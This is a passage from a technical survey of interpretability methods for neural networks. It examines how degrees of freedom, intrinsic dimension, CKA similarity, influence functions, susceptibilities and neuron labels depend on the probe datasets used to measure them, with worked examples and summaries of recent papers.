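|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50 | 69 |
| Real labels | 64 | 85 |

The shift adds 19 to the count for noise and 21 to the count for real labels, so its share is the average, 20. The same averaging gives a share of 15 for bias, the model's systematic error about the true function. The total of 85 is the sum of 50 from overfitting to noise, 15 from bias and 20 from the shift. The shift changes only the inputs used to score the model, so the model's coefficients stay the same.

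Patil and colleagues applied this division to three methods trained on 200 examples with 100 features, with new inputs that were scaled and moved. They tuned each method for the lowest error on the shifted inputs. Nearest-neighbour averaging had the smallest intrinsic complexity. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, had the smallest share from bias, as one might expect when the true function is linear. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had the smallest share from the shift.

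The shift's effect also depends on the model. With 1,000 uncorrelated features instead of 300, doubling the inputs raises the intrinsic count only from about 41 to 48. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that extra parameters can make a related model more robust to covariate shift. They also found that changing the scale of the inputs can affect bias in unexpected ways, so the result for pure noise may not carry over to real labels.

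### The same function from two procedures

Suppose ten labels lie exactly on a straight line. Fitting a line by least squares and joining neighboring points with straight segments produce the same function between the first and last points. At the training inputs, however, least squares has 2 degrees of freedom and joining the points has 10, because degrees of freedom depend on how each procedure would respond to other labels, and the two would respond differently.

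The |x| network is another example. If someone sets its weights by hand, no training label affects its output, so the classical count is zero. The count can be well above zero if training on noisy labels happens to produce the same weights.

Degrees of freedom are therefore a property of a fitting procedure and its training inputs, rather than of the finished network. For the measurements considered so far, the weights and the measuring procedure determined the result on every probe distribution. But two networks with identical weights can have different degrees of freedom on the same distribution because they were trained differently.

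We can calculate a similar count for a neural network by following its training. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates the change in a prediction at each training step by a linear function of the change in the network's weights. With squared loss, that change depends linearly on the labels. Adding up the steps gives each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term from the network's starting weights. The weights on the labels are the smoothing weights, and the sum of their squares gives the count. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximation error was negligible when the training steps were small.

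Jeffares and colleagues used this method on networks of increasing width trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs. As width increased, the count rose at the training images but fell at new images once the networks were wide enough to fit the training labels exactly. This is good evidence that the gap between training inputs and new inputs is not limited to linear models.

They found a similar divergence between the two counts in grokking, the delayed generalisation that Cullen and colleagues studied. A later paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), lists effective parameters as one of several perspectives on grokking. It also cautions that researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data only by greatly inflating the network's starting weights. The divergence may therefore help explain grokking without being common in ordinary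 training.

The calculation needs gradients for every training example and every probe input at every training step, so someone who has only a network's final weights can't do it. Jeffares and colleagues expect it to take too much computation to be practical for extremely large networks.

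## Intrinsic dimension and similarity scores across probe datasets

Researchers can measure a layer's intrinsic dimension from its activations on a probe dataset, without the record of training that degrees of freedom require. Each input gives one point, with as many coordinates as the layer has units, and the points form a cloud. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A cloud that lies along a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the layer has thousands of units.

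Intrinsic dimension is different from the number of dimensions that the activations span. On a dataset with both positive and negative numbers, the hidden activations of the |x| network span two dimensions, but they lie on two half-lines that meet at the origin. One coordinate describes either half-line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 whether or not the dataset includes negative numbers.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

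A common estimator uses the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. Suppose the cloud has d dimensions and is evenly dense around the point. The volume of a ball of radius r is then proportional to r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so it lies within r₂/m of the point with probability m^(−d). The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds m with probability m^(−d). For N points, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

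d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

If ln μ averages 0.5, the estimate is 2. If it averages 0.05, meaning the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is 20.

The estimate of intrinsic dimension can depend on the number of inputs as well as their content. If twenty random points lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.01 wide, neighboring points are mostly a few hundredths apart, so they look like points on a line and the estimate is close to 1. With a million points, neighbors are about 0.0001 apart and the estimate is close to 2. The better answer is 1 if the strip's width is noise, and 2 otherwise.

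Researchers therefore repeat the estimate with more distant neighbours and look for a range in which it stays steady. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used the ratio of the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours, often with k = 32. Setting k = 1 gives the two-neighbour method.

### Layer profiles on different text

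Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at every layer of five language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile. From each collection they took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens and recorded the activations at the last token. These activations have 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten.

In all five models, the dimension rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 in four of the models and around layer 17 in OPT. In each model, it began at nearly the same layer on all three text collections, but its height varied and was lowest on the novels. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the novels, which were all in lower case, were the least similar to the models' training data. They chose k separately for each model and collection, but halving or doubling it barely changed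 the estimates, so the choice of k probably doesn't explain the difference in height.

They then shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into passages, which preserves how often each token occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak's position is therefore stable across ordinary text but not across all strings of tokens, so calling it invariant requires specifying the datasets over which it holds.

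Earlier results on text were less uniform. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) found a fairly flat profile on most datasets and differently shaped profiles on a few small groups of datasets.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that shuffling had the opposite effect. Averaged over 2,244 prompts, fully shuffled text had a higher dimension than intact text. Each point cloud in this experiment contained the tokens of a single prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues' clouds contained the last tokens of thousands of separate passages. Both results can hold for the same model, since the tokens of one coherent passage may vary in only a few ways while passages on different subjects vary in many.

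The form of the prompt matters too. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) gave six models questions preceded by different numbers of worked examples. The profiles for different numbers of examples were similar in the early layers but diverged from the middle of the network onwards. In the last layers, the dimension was lower in set-ups where the activations clustered more closely by answer letter.

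*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak two-neighbour estimates of about 19 to 22 for six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. This range is narrow for such different models, but other text could well give a different range, since the height of the peak changed with the text in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Two models and two variables

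Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. One of the most widely used is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains the score as the cosine of the angle between two tables, each of which records how similar one network makes every pair of inputs. It is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other.

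Suppose model A represents each image by its brightness u and its colour v, model B by u alone, and model C by v alone. If u and v are uncorrelated in the probe dataset, XᵀX for model A has entries proportional to var(u) and var(v) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives

CKA(A, B) = var(u) / √(var(u)² + var(v)²).

The score for A and C is the same with u and v swapped.

| Variance of u | Variance of v | CKA of A and B | CKA of A and C |
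|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The models are the same in every row. On photographs that vary little in colour, B seems almost identical to A and C almost unrelated to it, and the reverse is true on photographs that vary little in brightness. Correlations in the data also affect the scores. If u and v always rise and fall together in the same proportion, all three models have a CKA of 1 with one another, even though B has no access to colour and C has none to brightness.

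### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Real models could differ less from one dataset to another than A, B and C do. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tests this with 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, satellite photographs and medical scans. The paper computes linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlates the 2,016 scores from one dataset with those from another.

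The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average, the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical images correlated weakly with scores on almost every other dataset. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets, which describes the scores' values better than their order. A correlation is unaffected if every score rises or falls by the same amount, so the scores can keep their order even when their values change.

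The training objective had the largest influence on how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets, while architecture and model size mattered less. Thirty of the models were trained to predict category labels, 20 were trained on images without labels (self-supervised models), and 14 were trained to match images with text. Similarities among the self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between label-trained and image-text models were the least consistent.

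These groups also differ in their training data, because only the image-text models were trained on the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues therefore chose six models that combined the three objectives with two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. The self-supervised group again gave the most consistent similarities. One explanation they offer is that the other two objectives tie a model's features to the categories in its training data, so the features work less well on images without those categories.

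Local similarity measures were more sensitive to the choice of images. Linear CKA mainly reflects the large-scale arrangement of the inputs, while a local version with a narrow Gaussian kernel gives weight only to inputs that lie close together. On ImageNet, linear CKA stabilized at 10,000 images, while the local version needed 30,000 and even then varied slightly more between random samples of images. Image-text models were more consistent than label-trained models under linear CKA but less consistent under the local version.

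Ciernik and colleagues also found that on most datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet this relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA.

### From a thousand captioned pictures to 15 million

The weak relationship on ImageNet is a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the lists shared. More capable language models shared more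 neighbours with the vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the share of the ten closest neighbours that both models had in common fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still thousands of times what chance would produce, but it means that the two models have almost no close neighbours in common.

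For example, suppose two models sort images into the same 100 categories but arrange the images within each category independently. With 1,000 images, ten per category, an image's nine nearest neighbours are the rest of its category in both models, so the overlap is 1. With a million images, each category has 10,000, and two independent choices of nine neighbours overlap by only about 0.0009. If the number of neighbours grows to 9,999, the overlap is 1 again. The overlap changes even though the models share the same categories and differ in how they arrange images within them at both dataset sizes.

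Koepke and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The advantage of stronger language models disappeared with ten neighbours among a million pairs, but returned when the number of neighbours was 1% of the collection. Two language models, or two vision models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Enlarging the dataset therefore doesn't remove agreement on fine detail where such agreement exists.

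Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. They measured overlap on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Each doubling of the set reduced overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by 14% between vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their random seed. Overlap expected by chance would halve with each doubling. This explanation is compatible with that of Koepke and colleagues, who also describe a fixed number of neighbours as a finer test in a larger set. The remaining dispute is about how much fine agreement "convergence" requires. If convergence means a single shared representation, the fine disagreement between vision and language models is evidence against it.

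The number of inputs also affects CKA, for a different reason. If someone shuffles the inputs of one network so that they no longer match the other's, the average CKA isn't zero. Shi and colleagues give it as

√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of directions over which each network's activations vary. If both are 100, the chance score is about 0.10 on 1,024 inputs and 0.01 on 10,000. Wider models tend to have more such directions, so they can seem more alike by chance.

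Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the inputs many times and rescaling the scores so that typical chance values count as zero. On the same 1,024 pairs that Huh and colleagues used, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the dataset, and Koepke and colleagues point out that such neighbourhoods are "local" only in a coarse sense.

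The method may also explain the loss of the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it, and Shi and colleagues found that the correction then depends on the layers with the highest chance scores. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, corrected CKA still rose with model size in all four families of language models they tested. Two of those families had only three sizes each, so this is weak evidence for global convergence, but it leaves the question open.

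Correcting for a limited sample can also make similarity scores too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers have only a sample of both the inputs and the neurons. The error grows with intrinsic dimension. It matters mainly for brain recordings, because researchers can record every unit of an artificial network.

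*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for global convergence by connecting all the inputs with the shortest possible tree for each model and counting the links that two models share. Shared links generally became more common as models grew, though agreement on the links' lengths was weaker. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence concerns nearest neighbours.

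### Changing what the inputs show

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) doubts that models alone can fully explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the model and its input data. Short captions, for example, omit much of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap between vision and language models by using an AI model to write longer captions for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

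The apparent size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its level between two vision models, but the corresponding figure was only 51–58% for a measure that compares the full ranking of distances between images. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, so CKA can be high even when models agree only on the directions of greatest variance, as with models A and B.

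Comparisons between models and brains also depend on the images used. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared 37 vision and language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. It found two routes through the visual brain, one more sensitive to scene layout and the other to people and animals. In two other brain-scan datasets, the same brain areas resembled the models, but the full two-route pattern appeared only when the images were rich in scenes and social content.

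## Influence functions and susceptibilities across probe distributions

Intrinsic dimension and CKA describe how a network with fixed weights arranges its inputs. An influence function estimates how the weights would change if one training example counted for more, and how that would affect the network's output on another input, called a query. It therefore depends on two datasets, the training set and the set of queries.

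*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces influence functions to robust statistics in the 1970s. Retraining the network without an example measures that example's influence directly, but doing this for every example usually takes far too much computation.

### Two datasets in one formula

Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on training example i, and suppose the trained weights w* minimise the sum of these losses. Let φ(w) be the loss on a query. If we give example i slightly more weight, the minimum moves, and φ changes at the rate

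IF = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*).

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, measures how strongly the training set resists moving the weights in each direction. The gradient ∇φ converts the movement into a change in the query's loss. A negative influence means upweighting the example in training would lower that loss. The query affects the influence only through ∇φ, while the training set determines ∇ℓᵢ, H and w*.

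A model with two weights is enough to show both effects. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Its training set contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) twice each, once with answer 1 and once with answer −1. Both weights are zero at the minimum training loss. Let A be the example with input (1, 0) and answer 1, and B the example with input (0, 1) and answer 1. The correct answer to each query is 1.

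| Training set | Query input | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | (1, 2) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Four examples | (2, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Four examples and eight more | (1, 2) | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The eight extra examples all have the input (0, 1) and the answer 0. The model already fits them perfectly, so the best weights are still zero, but the diagonal entry of H for w₂ is now five times as large. B has more influence than A in the first row and less in the other two, although the model is the same in all three. As with degrees of freedom, the weights alone don't determine these numbers.

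The formula fails when the loss is flat in some direction, because H then has no inverse. This is the normal situation for neural networks, and a common remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of H. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid H altogether. They sample low-loss weights near w*, as for the LLC, and compute

BIF = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w)).

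If weights that do badly on example i also tend to do badly on the query, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. The training set now determines which weights the sampler visits, as H did in the classical formula.

Kreer and colleagues show that, for models in which the classical formula is valid, it gives the leading term of the Bayesian formula. In the first row of the table, with a flat prior, the Bayesian influences are −0.625 and −1.5, while the classical ones are −0.5 and −1. The differences come from squared terms that the classical formula leaves out. Repeating the whole training set 100 times would divide the classical values by 100 and the differences by 10,000.

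In Pythia-2.8B, the Bayesian influence function linked words to their translations and "3" to "three". It also predicted the results of retraining on altered data about as well as the best classical approximations did. Its definition includes an inverse temperature and a localisation strength, and there is little theory on how to choose them. In the retraining tests, at least, the results were stable over a wide range of settings.

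### When the ranking changes

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how 200 fine-tuning examples affect which requests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. Half of the examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and half paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The researchers used three main sets of evaluation prompts. On each set, they fitted a linear formula that predicts refusal from 75 sparse autoencoder features. They then simulated one training step on each fine-tuning example and scored the example by how far the step strengthened the formula's existing coefficients.

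One set was half harmful and half harmless, and the other two contained only harmful prompts. The queries determine both the formula and the responses that show how a training step changes it. Scores from different sets therefore refer to different targets, and an example's rank can change even though the network and the example stay the same.

The formula also roughly predicted refusal. On the mixed set, it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. On a harmful set with equal numbers of refusals and answers, the advantage was 13.9 points.

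One could test the training set's role by keeping a network's weights fixed and computing influences with different training data, as in the last row of the table, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Rankings can also differ when both datasets stay the same. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that random starting weights and the random order of examples can produce different networks from one training set. They therefore try to predict how the data affect the distribution of outputs over many training runs. Some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean, so measuring only their influence on the average output could miss them.

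### From a query to a component

The covariance formula still works if φ describes part of the network instead of a query. Elliott and Murfet use this to present influence functions and susceptibilities as two versions of one calculation.

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, with average losses L and L′. Mixing a small fraction h of q′ into q changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The sampler then visits weights w with probability proportional to

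exp(−nβ(L(w) + hΔL(w))) × prior(w).

The average of φ over these weights is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating the top integral at h = 0 contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average over the sampled weights. Differentiating the bottom one contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. The susceptibility χ is the total divided by nβ:

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

For a component such as an attention head, φ is the rise in the training loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only that component's weights vary. The average rise is proportional to the component's estimated LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shift. The covariance uses weights sampled with the original training data, so researchers can reuse one set of samples for any number of probe distributions.

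Suppose the inputs to the |x| network are 1 and −1 in equal numbers, and only the two units' output weights vary. Up to a common positive factor, the susceptibilities are:

| Probe inputs | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | −1 | +1 |
| All −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Half 1, half −1 | 0 | 0 |

More inputs of 1 would constrain the first unit's weight more tightly, so its susceptibility to them is negative. The last row is zero because the probe distribution matches the training distribution. A researcher who used only that row would find no difference between the units.

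Baker and colleagues also compute susceptibilities for single tokens. They interpret a negative value as a sign that a component helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token. But a positive value does not always indicate suppression, since the second unit's value of +1 in the first row only means that the unit is irrelevant to positive inputs.

### The response matrix

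A response matrix X collects the susceptibilities, with one row per probe distribution and one column per component. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with another version of their simulated magnet, in which an open region, A, borders two smaller regions, B and C, that have a wall between them. They picked two spins in each region and recorded how each one covaried with the total spin of every region. All six covaried most strongly with their own region, and the spins in B and C hardly covaried with each other's regions.

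Of the two spins in A, the upper one had a covariance of about 15 with B and 3 with C, while the lower one had about 4 with B and 13 with C. Someone who measured only one spin might have thought A was connected mainly to a single neighbour.

For networks, the theory expresses a change in the data as a combination of patterns, such as repeated phrases or closing brackets. Covariance is linear, so a component's response to the whole change is the sum of its responses to the patterns, each multiplied by how much of that pattern the change contains. In matrix form,

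X = CP.

Each row of C represents one probe distribution and lists how much of each pattern it adds or removes relative to the training distribution. Each row of P represents one pattern and lists how strongly each component responds to it.

Baker and colleagues derived this equation for changes that affect which tokens follow a given context but not how often contexts occur. Moving from English to program code changes both. Gordon and colleagues later derived an equation of the same form for increasing the weight of a single token in context.

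Suppose there are two patterns and two attention heads, and P is the identity matrix, so each head responds to exactly one pattern. Then X = C. Here are two choices of probe distributions.

| | C | Independent structures visible in X |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | [[1, 1], [2, 2]] | 1 |
| Second choice | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 2 |

With the first choice, both probe distributions contain the patterns in equal amounts, so the heads always respond equally and a researcher would take them for one structure. With the second choice, each distribution isolates one pattern, and the heads respond differently. P is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probe data.

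Even a good choice of probe distributions doesn't determine the patterns uniquely. For any invertible matrix A, the matrices CA and A⁻¹P have the same product as C and P. Researchers can observe X but neither factor, so they can count the independent structures in X but need a further assumption to identify them. Baker and colleagues use PCA, which assumes perpendicular directions. PCA also subtracts each column's average first, so it would need a third probe distribution to find both structures in this example.

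The number of probe distributions also limits how many independent structures can be found. Thirteen collections of text can reveal at most 13, however many the network has. Using single tokens as rows removes this limit.

### Induction heads in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues studied the two-layer transformer in which Wang and colleagues had found two induction heads. The model has 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, most of which were parts of the Pile, and applied PCA to each layer's susceptibilities.

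| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component is nearly uniform across heads and separates the ends of words from their beginnings, so it mainly reflects that the model has learned where words start and stop. The second component separates the two induction heads, and the three first-layer heads that supply them with information, from the other heads. In the text, it contrasts repeated phrases with word endings.

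In the second layer, this separation is based on only 0.39% of the variance, but it is unlikely to be noise. The induction circuit appeared in the second component in all four models trained from different random seeds. The results also barely changed over ten fresh samples of tokens, though neither check varied the kind of text.

In a second analysis, each row was a whole dataset at one stage of training instead of a single token. The first three components had shares of 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63%. The heads that handle memorised token sequences now stood out in the second component, and the induction heads stood out in the third. Both analyses showed the same groups of heads, but their apparent importance depended on what the rows contained.

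Some probe datasets revealed very little. Shifting the data towards ordinary web pages, which make up about 18% of the Pile, produced small responses that were similar for most heads. Baker and colleagues write that this shift was not enough to "break the symmetry" between heads. The overall responses were small because positive and negative responses to individual tokens nearly cancelled, although the individual responses were not small. The same cancellation occurs in the last row of the |x| table, where the probe distribution matches the training distribution.

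Other datasets made particular heads stand out. One first-layer head had an unusually negative susceptibility to GitHub code but not to legal text or posts from Hacker News. It responds strongly to spaces, which occurred about 43,000 times in the code sample, 32,000 in the legal text and 16,000 in the posts. Without the code sample, this head might not have seemed unusual.

The researchers mixed only 10% of each probe dataset into the training data so that the trained weights would stay close to a minimum of the new loss. They also warn against comparing the sizes of responses to different datasets, because a dataset further from the training data is a larger perturbation.

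### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, Pythia-14M, and 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile. They represented each token as a list of 32 susceptibilities, one per component of the model. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

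They found 510 such clusters. One contains months and seasons, and another contains variable names that follow a multiplication sign. Opening brackets fall into different clusters depending on whether they begin a function's arguments or label an option in a list. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Most of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are fairly specific. But the researchers tested the features on the same tokens that produced the clusters, so the agreement doesn't show that either method would find these patterns in other text.

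The clusters also persisted in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers rebuilt the links from a larger model's susceptibilities, the original clusters still had noticeably fewer outside links than random groups of tokens. A new search in each larger model found between 241 and 358 clusters, most of which had also appeared in Pythia-14M. This is strong evidence that the clusters are not peculiar to one small model, but it doesn't test whether they depend on the data, because all of these models were trained on the Pile and the researchers used the same tokens each time.

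In another comparison, the researchers changed how the training data enter the measurement by sampling weights from Gaussian noise around the trained weights, without favouring low training loss. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, and the components responded more similarly. The shape of the loss landscape evidently adds detail, but a good deal of clustering remains without it.

### Would other text give the same clusters?

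A token's raw susceptibilities depend on the network, the training data and the token's context, but not on the rest of the probe dataset. A passage included in two probe datasets would therefore have the same raw susceptibilities in both, apart from sampling error. This part of the measurement fits the view that a network has a fixed pattern of responses to data.

The clusters are less reliable, because every step after the raw measurement compares tokens with one another. The researchers rescale each component's responses using their average and spread over the whole dataset. Whether two tokens are among each other's 45 nearest neighbours depends on what else is in the sample. The search also discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens, so it can find a pattern that occurs in only one part of the Pile only if the pattern appears at least about once in every 3,000 tokens there.

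Some clusters depend on particular kinds of text. One consists of the answers "True" and "False" in generated mathematics problems, and another of commas in lists of email addresses. Both would certainly disappear if the dataset contained no such problems or lists. The cluster of prepositions, with 7,071 tokens, would probably reappear in almost any English text, perhaps with different boundaries. New text could also reveal clusters that the Pile sample was too small or too narrow to contain.

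Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to models trained on other data. Testing whether the findings depend on the probe dataset would be simpler, since it needs no new model. One could repeat the clustering on text from outside the Pile and check how many of the 510 patterns reappear.

### One task at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined Pythia-1B on a single task, closing nested brackets. They tested the assumption behind susceptibilities, that the loss landscape around a component reflects what the component does, but they didn't measure susceptibilities.

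They first identified a bracket-matching circuit by intervening on the network. Then, at 154 points in training, they measured how steeply the loss rose as they moved the weights of each of the model's 144 attention heads and other components. They defined the loss as the difference between the altered model's predictions and the original model's, which guarantees that the original weights are at a minimum. This removes a problem that affects LLC estimates on new data.

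Changes in steepness tracked changes in the effect of removing a component, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation held on independent inputs, but much of it reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about the roles of individual components. The independent inputs were bracket sequences too, and a component that matters little on them could matter a great deal on other text.

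Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions. At settings strict enough to prevent this, the prior alone determined the result and the data no longer affected it. Susceptibility estimates for large models use the same kind of sampler, so they may partly describe networks that behave differently from the trained one.

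### Programs whose structure is known

Nobody has a complete account of a language model's internal structure to check a response matrix against. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies simple programs whose every step is known. Its main example accepts a string if it contains an A or a 0. Each program reads one symbol at a time and moves between five states: a start, two intermediate states, "accept" and "reject".

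To obtain a loss landscape, the researchers let a program misread its own instructions with some probability. The loss is the squared probability of ending in the wrong state, averaged over a finite set of test strings. Each component is one instruction, such as which state to enter after reading an A in the first intermediate state.

Snikkers and colleagues examined 38,019 programs that gave the correct answer on every test string, so those answers could not distinguish them. Some of the programs send accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states, while others mix them. The researchers proved that when a program separates the two kinds of string, two particular blocks of the response matrix have rank at most 2. In their experiments the converse also held, so the ranks were enough to identify the programs with separate states.

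They also proved that a symmetry in a program produces a matching symmetry in the matrix if the input distribution has the same symmetry. For example, if swapping A with 0 and B with 1 leaves both the program and the input distribution unchanged, the corresponding swap of rows and columns leaves the matrix unchanged. If strings of As and Bs were more common than strings of 0s and 1s, the matrix could lack this symmetry even if the program had it.

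The choice of test strings limits what we can learn from the matrix. If every string consisted of As and Bs, the instructions for reading 0 and 1 would never run, and changing one of them would leave the loss at zero. That instruction's column of susceptibilities would then be zero, whether the instruction was right or wrong. Two programs that differed only in those instructions would have the same matrix.

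### Where an agent starts

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) applies the method to a network that guides a simulated mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. A probe distribution is a choice of starting positions for the mouse and cheese. The grid has few enough starting positions to measure the response to every one, which is impossible for text.

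In one experiment, the cheese was in a random position in 60% of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Early in training, the network responded mainly to starts with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it, where the mouse always is when the cheese is in that corner. Responses to other starts appeared later, around the time the agent learned to handle them. A probe set containing only corner positions would have missed this change.

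The responses kept changing after the agent's behaviour had almost settled. They first formed two clusters, which later merged as the responses became smaller. Since the set of starting positions was the same throughout, the change must have come from the network's weights.

Elliott and colleagues checked the results by altering the network's activations to steer the mouse. On average, the mouse was harder to steer away from directions identified using susceptibilities. Changing the mix of training episodes affected which directions these were. But a similar structure also formed in agents trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random, where the training distribution favours no direction. Something other than the starting positions must have caused those agents to treat some directions differently, such as the random initial weights or randomness during training.

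## Neuron labels, concept directions and linear probes across datasets

Unlike influence functions and susceptibilities, neuron labeling names what a neuron represents, such as "dog" or "song title". Researchers choose the name by comparing the neuron's activations with human concepts on a probe dataset. The name can depend on which concepts the dataset contains and how common they are.

### How a neuron gets its label

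The simplest way to label a neuron is to run the network on many inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for what the top ten or so have in common. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated part of this for image networks by scoring each neuron on how similar its five most strongly activating images were to one another. A neuron's top images were a worse guide to its response to test images that activated it less strongly, so a label based on the top images may describe only a small part of what the neuron does.

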